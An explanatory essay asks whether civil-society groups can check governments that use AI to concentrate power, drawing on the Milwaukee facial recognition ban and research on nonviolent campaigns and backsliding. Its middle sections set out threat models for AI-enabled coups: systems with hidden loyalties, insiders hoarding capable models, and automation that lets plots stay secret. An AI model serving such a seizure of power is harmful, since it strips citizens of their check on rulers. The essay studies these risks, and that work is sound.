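# Can civil society limit AI-enabled concentration of government power, and do its cheapest actions matter most?

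## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as campaign groups, unions, churches, professional bodies and the non-profit press. In democracies these groups watch what officials do, publish what they find, go to court and argue for different laws. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, filter what people read and assess citizens who deal with public agencies, and each task that software takes over needs fewer willing employees. Decisions may then shift to fewer people in government, because AI has replaced or outmatched those who could have refused or objected. That shift is AI-enabled concentration of government power. It is an open question how far civil society can limit it, and whether its cheapest actions, such as requesting public records or spending an evening testifying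 at city hall, make much difference.

### A ban in Milwaukee

Facial recognition software compares a face in surveillance footage with a database of photographs, such as mugshots, to find a possible match. In April 2025, the police in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, told the city's Fire and Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, that they wanted to get such software from a company called Biometrica in exchange for 2.5 million mugshots. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the police also admitted at that meeting that they had been asking other agencies to run searches for them for two to three years.

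The Wisconsin branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked Milwaukee police for records of their facial recognition requests. According to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026), the ACLU waited five months and threatened to sue before the department replied that it did not track these requests. A search of the city's email found 196,688 messages containing the words "facial recognition". The ACLU then narrowed its request to 16 cases that the police had cited in their own presentations, and found that the police reports in a handful of them never mentioned the software. Meanwhile, eleven members of the city council wrote to the police chief to oppose the technology, the city's Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against it, and residents kept coming to meetings for most of a year.

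On 5 February 2026 more than 60 of them packed a commission hearing and testified for about three hours. Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the police were still using the software. They were, and they had no written procedures for it. The next day Chief Jeffrey Norman banned all use by his officers and dropped the plan to acquire it. Three weeks later the county sheriff, who had signed a letter of intent with the same company, gave up her own plan "at this time", according to her statement in FOX6 News' *Milwaukee County Sheriff's Office won't use facial recognition tech* (2026).

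Did the action reach its goal? And did that change who holds power? These two questions apply to every campaign of this kind.

The Milwaukee campaigners achieved their goal. The department gave the hearing as its reason, but it also mentioned "national circumstances". This probably meant the federal immigration crackdown in neighbouring Minnesota, which many speakers had raised, so timing may have helped the campaigners.

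It is harder to tell whether the ban limits power, because Norman issued it and can lift it himself. He had more or less told the commission that the police would end up with the tool anyway, and his ban runs only until the department has written a policy on its use. The commission could have written that policy itself until 2023, when the state legislature removed that power through Act 12. According to *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026), the commission can still issue directives to the chief, and the city council can change a police policy by a two-thirds vote. The council can't act this way until a policy exists, so its formal say over the software begins at about the time the ban is due to end.

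None of this changed in February. Some commissioners did tell Morales and Gutierrez that a packed room changes the power dynamics. They are surely right about the night itself, but that influence lasts only as long as people keep coming. The ACLU of Wisconsin welcomed the ban but said that Norman still had to prove his department would follow through. Seven months later, Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* that the police no longer used the technology, but that criminal cases in which they had used it were still in the system.

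### Three kinds of accountability

Political scientists have a vocabulary for the people and bodies that restrained the Milwaukee police. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, define accountability as the constraints that actually operate on a government's use of power, because it has to justify what it does and may suffer for it. They sort these constraints by who applies them:

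- Horizontal accountability comes from other parts of the state, such as courts, legislatures and ombudsmen, which can demand information and punish misconduct.
- Vertical accountability comes from citizens, through elections and political parties.
- Diagonal accountability comes from the press and civil society, which dig out information, spread it and press officials to change course.

Other scholars call the last kind "social" accountability. Lührmann and colleagues prefer "diagonal" because its success depends on the other institutions. A journalist can show that a minister broke the law, but it takes a judge, a legislature or an electorate to fine or dismiss the minister. O'Donnell (1998) made a similar point about new democracies. He thought media coverage and public demands were extremely important, but warned that where no state agency has the authority to investigate and punish,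 they may only leave the public disillusioned with the government, or with democracy itself.

The three kinds can also change at different times. Lührmann and colleagues measure them using experts' ratings of whole countries. Their measures show horizontal accountability in South Africa beginning to improve in 1984, during apartheid. Diagonal accountability followed in 1990, after political prisoners were released, and vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections.

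In Milwaukee the records requests and the testimony were diagonal, and the commission was horizontal. One question from Fung drew out an admission of continuing use that five months of waiting for records had not produced. Three commissioners talked openly that evening about ordering the chief to stop, and Jannene reports that the police were facing both that possible order and public pushback when they backed down. Without the commission, which was already weakened, the residents would have had the same complaints but far less to threaten the chief with. Cheap actions seem to get much of their force from institutions like this one. If AI helps a government to sideline its courts, legislature and voters, civil society loses strength as well, even if the government bans no groups.

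Civil society groups also disagree with one another. The police officers' union is part of civil society because, like any other union, it is an organised group outside government and business, and it said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed" by the ban.

### Why an easy task can be unimportant

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money or labour does the most good, compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is a detailed version from an organisation that gives career advice. It credits the idea to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and uses the words "scale" and "solvability" for the first two factors. Importance is the good that would come of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the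 effort now going into it. Neglectedness depends on how little effort that is. Written as fractions, the three multiply into the quantity that a donor or a volunteer wants to know:

good done per extra unit of effort = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra unit of effort)

The intermediate terms cancel when the factors are multiplied. Because problems differ enormously, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying.

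80,000 Hours' best-known warnings are about problems that are large and neglected but hard to make progress on. Its example is ageing, which lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes work on the causes of ageing, but many scientists doubt that they could do much about it. The opposite case, a problem that is easy to solve but less important, matters more here. On the organisation's illustrative scores, sparing American teachers five minutes of needless paperwork a day rates 6 for importance, and ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics rates 16. Suppose that the two problems are equally neglected, and that doubling the effort would eliminate the paperwork entirely (a tractability of 8) but only a thousandth of the other risk (a tractability of 2). The totals are 14 and 18, and that four-point gap means that work on the far harder problem still does a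 hundred times as much good per unit of effort. 80,000 Hours calls such figures extremely approximate, but the example depends only on which total is higher.

They also caution that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that mixing definitions distorts the result. This is an easy mistake to make with civil society. Getting one police department to stop using facial recognition is tractable but modestly important, while keeping AI from concentrating government power is enormously important but of unknown tractability. Combining the tractability of the first problem with the importance of the second produces a score that applies to neither.

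80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which covers companies as well as governments, rates the problem's potential scale as very high but says of tractability that it is "hard to tell yet", since so few people have tried anything. The organisation knew of a few dozen people working on the risk from AI specifically. It also notes that many people in government, law and civil society work against concentrated power in general, and the ACLU's staff in Wisconsin presumably belong to that larger group. How neglected the problem looks therefore depends a good deal on who is counted.

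### The claim, and what counts as low-cost

An immediate win is the direct goal of an action, such as a cancelled contract, a court order or a changed vote. Impact is how much the action changes the chance that a government ends up with concentrated power, or the degree to which it does. Judging impact requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the action. In Milwaukee, the immediate win was a ban and an abandoned purchase. The known use that it ended was small, 18 investigations by the ACLU's count of November 2025, though the software would have let the police do far more. Several speakers at the hearing feared the federal government most, and a directive to Milwaukee's officers does not bind federal agents.

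The claim under test is that low-cost civil-society activity is tractable and likely to make a large difference. Kerley (2025), in *Autocrats’ Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*, writes of small groups that work with "a tiny fraction of the resources available to states and corporations", and expects grassroots efforts to be pivotal to the future of freedom. Her examples include campaigners in Peru, Brazil and Ukraine who used AI to sort public documents for signs of corruption, and researchers from Serbia to the Philippines who uncovered the terms of Chinese technology deals. Kerley does not measure how much this cheap work changed, and she works for the National Endowment for Democracy, which funds groups of this sort. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, call civil society a "counterpower" that might be the best hope of keeping AI from concentrating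 power in a few hands, provided that it has secure funding, shared methods and allies among regulators.

Here, an action is low-cost if a few people can carry it out lawfully on a small organisation's budget, without risking their jobs or their liberty. A records request is about the cheapest such action. In July 2019 someone used MuckRock, a website that files these requests and posts the replies, to ask the Milwaukee police about facial recognition. MuckRock's *Facial Recognition* (2019) contains the correspondence, which took a few emails. Writing to councillors, testifying at hearings and reading contracts carefully cost somewhat more, and a small legal team is near the upper limit.

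The last step can make a campaign look easier than it was, though. The hearing took one evening, but the people who filled it had been working towards it for years. Members of the Milwaukee Turners, the city's oldest civic group, had been discussing facial recognition for almost five years before the ban, and in 2024 they set up a programme to study what powers the commission still had.

Mass mobilisation, such as a general strike or a sustained street movement, is a different kind of action. It needs thousands of people, many of whom risk their wages or worse, and it works through leverage, the pressure people can put on a government by refusing to cooperate with it. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their power if machines did all the economic and military work, because people would have no labour worth withholding. A records request depends instead on an official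 who has to answer it and a court that can enforce that duty, both of which may or may not survive the same change.

### Three ways for the claim to fail

A cheap action contributes to the outcome only if it wins, the win lasts and the win matters, so the chances multiply.

Some actions fail. The Milwaukee police said they had no documents relevant to the 2019 request. In California a trial court threw out a challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches of licence-plate data, according to *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that helped to bring the case. Other results count as victories but have changed nothing yet. On 1 October 2026 a federal judge allowed three unions to continue their suit against the Departments of State and Homeland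 Security over the surveillance of social media, which EFF (2026) announced as a victory.

Other wins fade with time. The Milwaukee ban is temporary by design, and the sheriff's promise covered only the present. An August 2026 memo from Milwaukee County (2026) described her office's work with the county's technology staff on a policy framework to govern the use of facial recognition. The framework could be strict, and the sheriff has not reversed her decision, but writing rules for the tool suggests that her office may not have given it up for good.

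A win can also remain in force but make no difference. The clearest way this happens is substitution, in which the government reaches the same end through another supplier, agency, tool or legal basis. In July 2022, for example, the New Orleans city council passed an ordinance that limited police use of facial recognition. ASIS's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the Washington Post later found the police had "secretly relied" on a private network of cameras. The network's software scanned for wanted people around the clock and sent officers the name and location of each possible match through a mobile app.

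## How could AI free a government from the people who can check it?

In New Orleans, software monitored the cameras around the clock, and officers got involved when it sent an alert to their phones. Without the software, people would have had to watch in shifts, and any of them could have objected or told a reporter.

Governments depend on this kind of cooperation, and most of it goes unnoticed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why states serve their citizens as well as they do. Citizens have some explicit control through elections and public consultations. They also have implicit control, because a state needs them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff its offices, and so has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control may matter more, and that people underrate it because nobody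 has seen a state without it. They cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive in large part because they relied on their populations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

If machines can do this work, a ruler no longer has to convince the people who used to do it that it is acceptable. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of how many people large undertakings need: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most abrupt version of the danger, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize a state. Kulveit and colleagues examine a slow version that nobody has to plan. In their account, politicians eventually lose control too, because they come to rely on AI for advice on what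 to legislate and even on what the law is.

### Soldiers and police

A ruler who wants to stay in power by force needs soldiers and police who will obey, or who at least won't help the other side. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two constraints. If a government does too much harm to the population its troops come from, the troops may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse a particular order. Political scientists call it defection when soldiers, police, officials or business allies withdraw their support, and it can bring down a ruler even if few people actively rebel. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

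Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could remove this obstacle for plotters. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. The people who build the systems could hide loyalties in them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Some of this could happen openly. An army might rush to train its systems to obey the head of state rather than the law because a rival power was ahead, and there would then be no officer to ask whether an order is legal. 80,000 Hours adds that someone with a large lead in hacking could disable an automated army or take it over.

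Established democracies almost never have coups, though, and machines may not make them easy. Drones need people to supply them with fuel, ammunition, spare parts and data links. A weapon that performs well against a foreign army may be useless for clearing a square full of unarmed citizens, which is what a frightened ruler most needs to do. Generals, intelligence chiefs and party leaders would also lose from a force that one person controlled, and they could probably anticipate it. A ruler who couldn't inspect the software would also have to worry that it was secretly built to obey someone else.

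Automation would probably reduce the number of people a ruler depends on long before it ended that dependence. The remaining technicians and suppliers would each have more leverage than an ordinary soldier, since one refusal could ground a fleet. But there would be few of them, and a government can watch and screen a few hundred people much more closely than an army, and pay them more.

### How many people can keep a secret?

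Fewer participants also means fewer people who could expose an unlawful plan. Suppose the plan needs *N* people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is then 0.99^*N*, which is under 1% for 500 people, about 50% for 69, and about 82% for 20. On these assumptions, a plan that would almost certainly have been exposed will probably stay secret if the ruler replaces 480 of the 500 people with software.

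Independence is the unrealistic part. Plotters recruit people who already agree with them, the same threat frightens everyone at once, and one person who speaks out may embolden the next. To see how much this matters, suppose instead that in half of all such plans everyone is too loyal or too scared to talk, and that in the other half each person has a 2% chance of talking. The average is still 1%, but the results look very different:

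| People in the plan | Chance of secrecy if each decides independently | Chance of secrecy if half of all plans have no possible leaker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% |

A large staff protects the public much less in the last column, because adding loyalists to a group of loyalists doesn't raise the risk of a leak. The ruler therefore gains less from automation. Cutting the staff from 500 to 20 raises the chance that the secret holds from 50% to 83%, which is a big gain but much smaller than the jump from 0.7%.

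The formula also counts only people who understand what they are part of. It gives essentially no chance of secrecy when applied to the Manhattan Project's 130,000 employees, yet the American public learned of the bomb only after Hiroshima. Managers had told most of the workforce nothing about what it was building. A handful of those who did know passed the designs to the Soviet Union. Exposing a secret project also doesn't stop it unless a court, legislature or army unit acts.

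A thousand copies of one AI model share the same training, so they shouldn't be counted as if they were a thousand people. If one copy would carry out an illegal order, nearly all of them probably would. This could help or hurt a plotter, depending on whether the developers trained the model to refuse such orders.

### Civil servants

Governments use force as a last resort, and most of their work is done by officials who assess taxes, decide applications, keep records and draft rules. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even rigid laws reach citizens through the judgement of the officials who apply them. Some officials refuse to do what they are asked. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred of the president's opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, and they agreed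 to do nothing. If a program had selected tax returns for audit, anyone with the right password could have used it to target the people on the list.

Refusals like this delay a ruler's plans, and sometimes cause a scandal if the official talks. Automating the work is attractive partly because it avoids them. Kulveit and colleagues list the usual arguments for automation, such as lower long-run costs, no fixed working hours and more consistent decisions. They also give a less comfortable argument, which could appeal to both a reformer and a would-be autocrat, that AI systems don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience, provided that somebody controls them.

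If AI systems draft statutes and help interpret them, the law may become too complicated for citizens, or even legislators, to follow without more AI. Oversight boards could still exist but be unable to understand what they oversee. This would hurt cheap civil-society work in particular, because a records request is useful only if the agency keeps an intelligible record. Police in Milwaukee could not supply a list of their own facial recognition requests, even though human detectives had made them.

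In *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, offers no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They compare AGI's prophets to alchemists who expect a universal solvent to wash away human institutions. Their scepticism seems right about a whole ministry, because someone has to settle what an agency is for, deal with the cases that fit no category and take the blame when the system gets them wrong. But a ruler who wants to punish opponents may need to automate only the few posts where someone like Walters could get in the way, such as those responsible for choosing whom to audit, whose benefits to stop or whose visa to cancel.

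### Workers and taxpayers

Even people who never deal with the state directly have power over it, because it depends on what they produce. Workers' pay has made up around 60% of US national income for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, and consumer spending is around 70%. A government that ruins its workforce also ruins its budget. It relies on most people paying their taxes voluntarily, since no state has the resources to force everyone. If workers strike, output falls immediately, and a government that provokes enough of them can't outlast the strike.

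Earlier machines changed this bargain without ending it. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to know what to calculate, and workers whose tasks disappeared could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, think that AI may be different because it could do the new tasks as well. Tax revenue would then come mainly from the profits of AI companies. The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar income rather than by taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite with money that citizens could not withhold, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics.

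The comparison is suggestive but limited. Norway has had vast oil revenues since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Rich democracies would also have strong institutions before AI income arrived. If their voters kept control of the legislature, they could tax the AI companies and spend the money on themselves. AI income, like oil, might also belong to somebody. A government that drew most of its revenue from a handful of AI companies would depend on those companies rather than on its other taxpayers, and the companies' owners could have plans of their own. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue by 2032, and their executives, rather than the president, end up in charge.

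This would also need automation on a scale that nobody can date with confidence. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of AI being able to do every human task by 2047, but of automating every occupation only by 2116. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while humans still do a fifth of the necessary work, those workers can still bring the rest to a halt. Strikes by grid engineers or data-centre technicians might then matter more than strikes by whole industries do now, although such a small group would be easier to buy off.

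### An informed public

Strikes and mutinies depend on people knowing what is happening and expecting others to join in. Keeping them ignorant used to take many staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. A government needs its censors, propagandists and informers to cooperate, just as it needs its soldiers to, and they can leak information, work less hard or ignore what they see. Analysts also had to read the informers' reports, which limited how many people a state could follow closely.

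AI can do much of the listening, reading and sorting. It can also produce persuasive material and test which versions work, as advertisers already do. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more of their news and analysis through AI systems that select and rewrite it for each reader, and whoever controlled those systems could influence millions of people without recruiting any editors. 80,000 Hours calls the result "epistemic interference", in which most people can no longer understand what is going on or coordinate in their own interests. By 2035 in its scenario, the news, government briefings and the AI advisers that citizens consult all pass through systems that the same few executives control, and hardly anyone sees a reason to worry.

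Propaganda needs a near-monopoly on information, which is its main weakness. People who can choose between competing AI systems, foreign news and what their neighbours tell them are hard to deceive, and visible censorship may warn them that something is wrong. Rulers can be deceived too, since a president whose briefings come through a supplier's AI system sees what the supplier wants. Unlike the other mechanisms, propaganda leaves people's leverage intact. Deceived citizens still have their votes and their labour, and can use both once they learn the truth, whereas citizens whose labour nobody needs may be well informed and still have nothing to bargain with.

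### The case that AI is a normal technology

All four mechanisms assume that governments will adopt AI quickly and deeply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt this. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes their argument, first published in April 2025, as putting AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that several "speed limits" slow the path from a new capability to its economic effects. Someone has to turn the capability into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation.

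This would help civil society. A government agency that wants new software usually has to find the money, sign a contract, retrain staff and write rules, and each step gives opponents something to request, read or testify about. The campaigners in Milwaukee had most of a year to organise because the city's police department needed an agreement with a supplier and answered to a commission.

A better AI model doesn't refute the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, and they warn that these new supporters may have misunderstood it. They ask how good the evidence behind someone's view of where AI is heading was if one product can change it. By the same reasoning, an impressive release shouldn't count for much against their argument, but fast and deep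 adoption would.

So far the economy looks the way Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. In May 2026 they recounted that Thompson accepted this part of their case because US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. He disagreed with them about safety, where he thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know in advance what dangers it will bring. In reply, they concede that the speed limits apply to organisations, and that an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. They rely instead on society building up its defences against misuse. They are wary of emergency decrees and other measures that bypass normal government, partly because these escape democratic accountability.

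A government that wants to escape its critics is hard to place in this scheme because it is both an organisation and a possible attacker. It has to go through every slow step to automate a tax office, but it needs only one officer with access to search for a critic's face. The Milwaukee police relied on other agencies' face searches for years before they proposed to buy anything, and the slow steps did not delay those searches.

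Armies may be an exception too. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, calls military AI an "abnormal" technology. Civilian organisations usually slow down when a tool is unproven or its failures are expensive. Military competition rewards early adoption despite those risks, others often bear the consequences of the experiments, and secrecy limits outside scrutiny. The article cites the spread of AI-enabled weapons in Sudan and elsewhere in Africa, and a race among the United States, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If the article is right, the normal-technology view is least reliable for armies, whose refusal matters most to a ruler.

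Power has also shifted when institutions had decades or longer to absorb a new technology. 80,000 Hours credits the printing press with helping to move power from the church to city merchants, and factory machinery with moving it from landowners to capitalists. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems improving themselves. He said he wasn't losing sleep over that possibility. Davidson and colleagues take it far more seriously, and much of the disagreement about how long people will keep their leverage is over whether such a discontinuity will happen.

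### Which dependence would lapse first?

AI will probably replace a government's human watchers first, because surveillance takes only cameras, data and software. The Carnegie Endowment's 2019 index of AI surveillance found the technology in at least 75 of 176 countries, with facial recognition in 64 of them. But governments still need people to act on what the technology detects. In New Orleans, for example, an officer still had to make the arrest.

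Office work may come next. 80,000 Hours thinks that junior white-collar jobs could be the first to go, leaving organisations with many managers who each supervise AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little help). In May 2026, Google said that a few dozen agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, found that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google hadn't made clear what it counted as human intervention. Google also hadn't released the code or logs, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied existing software. Kapoor and his colleagues still took the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no supervision. A civil service is much messier than an operating system, but these agents are closer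 to being able to process standard applications than to police a riot.

The need for workers and taxpayers should last longer, since it ends only when most of the economy runs without them, and the employment figures from 2026 show no sign of that. It is harder to predict how long rulers will need soldiers. Armies are buying autonomous weapons quickly, and the Pentagon set up its Replicator programme to field thousands of them. But these weapons fight alongside troops, and no known army could hold its own capital without soldiers. The danger might still come well before full automation. If a few battalions have been enough for a coup, a ruler may need only enough machines under their control to do the same work, as long as the army stays in its barracks.

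This order is a rough guess, and the dependences also affect one another. A general who considers refusing an order has to sound out other officers, and strikers have to find one another before they can stop work. A government that can read their messages may arrest the organisers at that stage, even while it still needs all its soldiers and workers. People's leverage could therefore weaken years before the government stops needing their labour, because they can no longer organise to use it.

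## How often has civil society stopped a government from taking too much power?

Some researchers count how many mass campaigns against governments won, and others count how many democracies survived after their leaders began to dismantle them. Almost every government in both counts still needed its soldiers, officials and workers, so the results show what organised citizens could do while they had that leverage. If AI weakens that leverage, citizens should succeed less often.

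### Campaigns to bring down a government

In the most influential count, the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared major campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones had succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They expanded the work into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 campaigns. Nearly all of these aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede.

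Their explanation relies on defection. More people, from more varied backgrounds, will join a campaign that doesn't require them to fight, and a large, varied crowd has more ways to win over those who keep a ruler in power. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

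By 2019 the list had grown to 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

On this definition, a campaign succeeds if it overthrows the government or wins independence within a year of its peak. Later events don't count. In Egypt, for example, the president fell in 2011 and the army took power again two years later. Toppling a ruler is also a different task from stopping an elected government that is gradually taking more power.

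Dworschak (2023) reran the book's eight main statistical models in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*. The estimates matched the published ones, but in three models the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant. The book had marked those three as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were jointly significant. Dworschak then took the most detailed model that still showed a significant effect, which used 134 campaigns, and added simulated failures based on real campaigns with incomplete data. Adding one failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make the effect insignificant, even at the lenient 10% level.

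The list very probably misses some failed nonviolent campaigns. A successful revolution makes the news whatever its methods, and so does a civil war, but a peaceful movement that fizzles out may get no attention abroad. Dworschak cites Fabrice Lehoucq, who argued that the list had missed 13 campaigns in South America. Eleven of them were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that there were some gaps but said Lehoucq might have used different criteria for what to include. Chenoweth and Stephan had also tried counting half of the violent campaigns as nonviolent failures, and violent campaigns still didn't succeed more often, though that check didn't control for the other factors in their models.

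Dworschak concludes only that the book's statistics don't show civil resistance beating violence, not that civil resistance fails. Few people who worry about AI and government power are choosing between nonviolent and violent resistance, so the success rate of nonviolent campaigns matters more to them than the comparison. Counting failed campaigns that are missing from the book's list would lower that rate. If another 30 nonviolent campaigns had failed unnoticed for every 100 on the list, the success rate would be 39% instead of 51%.

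### The 3.5% rule

Activists often quote another of Chenoweth's findings, that no government has withstood a campaign that involved 3.5% of the population at its peak. That is about 12 million people in the United States or 1.8 million in South Korea.

Chenoweth has since heavily qualified the 3.5% rule. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) presents it as a rule of thumb that describes past movements, with at least one exception. The movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed decisively, even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth also thinks that organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as large numbers, and often produce them. The Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, quotes Chenoweth's warning that large crowds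 usually reflect much broader support among people who stay at home.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people are more willing to join a protest when the government already looks likely to fall. Crowd estimates are unreliable too. For the largest protest against South Korea's president in December 2016, the organisers claimed about 2.3 million people, well above 3.5% of the population, while the police estimated fewer than half a million, under 1%.

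### Why campaigns have won less often since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns had success rates above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, with a high of 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% have succeeded, compared with 8% of violent campaigns. Meanwhile, people started 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from the previous record of 60 in the 2000s.

Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements than on governments becoming harder to beat. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. More than half of nonviolent movements now have a violent fringe, up from about a third. Organisers rely on demonstrations, which they can arrange quickly through social media, and neglect strikes and other kinds of noncooperation. Organising online makes movements easier for governments to watch. Governments may also have learned to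 infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, and they have less to fear from the United States, which has lost interest in promoting democracy.

More killing doesn't seem to be the main reason. Peace Science Digest, summarising Chenoweth's research, reports that mass killings of nonviolent movements had become rarer, although 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 had faced some lethal violence, up from 80% before.

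It is hard to separate the movements' own weaknesses from the effects of government action. Crowds may be smaller because the police have become better at frightening people away or arresting organisers early, and some violent fringes are the work of infiltrators. Chenoweth's main reply is that observers call a regime unshakeable until it falls and then say it was weak all along. That is a fair warning against hindsight, but it doesn't show that governments haven't adapted. Part of the fall in the success rate may also come from better reporting. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. If researchers now find more of the failed campaigns, the measured success rate will drop even if the real odds haven't changed.

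### When an elected leader is the threat

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. It may give the public no single moment for mass protest, and it is probably closer to what AI would assist in a country that still holds elections. Much of the data on it comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which combines ratings by thousands of country experts. V-Dem uses the broader term "autocratisation" for any substantial loss of democracy, whether an elected leader or a general causes it. In its March 2025 report, the institute counted 45 countries autocratising and 19 becoming more democratic.

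Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, used these data to separate two kinds of resilience: avoiding a decline, and surviving one that has started. They define an episode of autocratisation as starting when a country's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and they count it only if the total loss reaches 0.1. They found 96 such episodes in democracies between 1900 and 2019.

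Democracies are good at avoiding decline but bad at stopping it once it starts. In any given year since 1993, about 97% of those not already in decline stayed out of it, although at that rate roughly one in four would start to decline within a decade. Of the 84 episodes of decline that had ended by 2019, only 19 (23%) stopped before democracy broke down. The average episode lasted less than five years, so opponents had little time to organise. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) gives a lower breakdown rate, nearly 70%, because it counts all 96 episodes, including the 12 that were still going on.

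The 23% partly reflects the threshold. If opponents stop a leader before the score has fallen by 0.1, the attempt isn't counted as an episode, and their success falls in the 97%, along with the years when no leader made an attempt. Kaufman (2025) argues that studies of outright collapse leave out a much larger number of backsliding episodes that stop short of it. He also cites a finding that the share of countries that are democracies remains close to its all-time high, though the share that are liberal democracies has fallen from 24% to 19% since 2010.

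Boese and colleagues found that democracies with courts able to constrain the government, and those with a long history of democracy, were more likely both to avoid a decline and to survive one. Wealth was associated only with avoiding a decline. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, uses one equation to predict which of 3,759 country-years fall within an episode of decline, and a second to predict which of 330 years of decline end in breakdown. The factors tested include courts, legislatures, income, growth, neighbouring countries and past democracy. None of them measures civil society, so the study provides little evidence about whether campaign groups help democracies survive.

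In *What halts democratic erosion?*, Laebens and Lührmann (2021) looked directly at civil society in three countries where leaders damaged democracy without ending it: Benin (2007–2012), Ecuador (2008–2010) and South Korea (2008–2016). Parliaments and courts, voters and parties, and the press and civil society all played a part in each country. Erosion stopped when civil society and at least one of the others pressed the leader at the same time. Some opportunities to press the leader came from rules such as presidential term limits, and others from an economic downturn or public anger over corruption. In South Korea, President Park Geun-hye's approval rating had fallen to 5% by November 2016, shortly before parliament impeached her.

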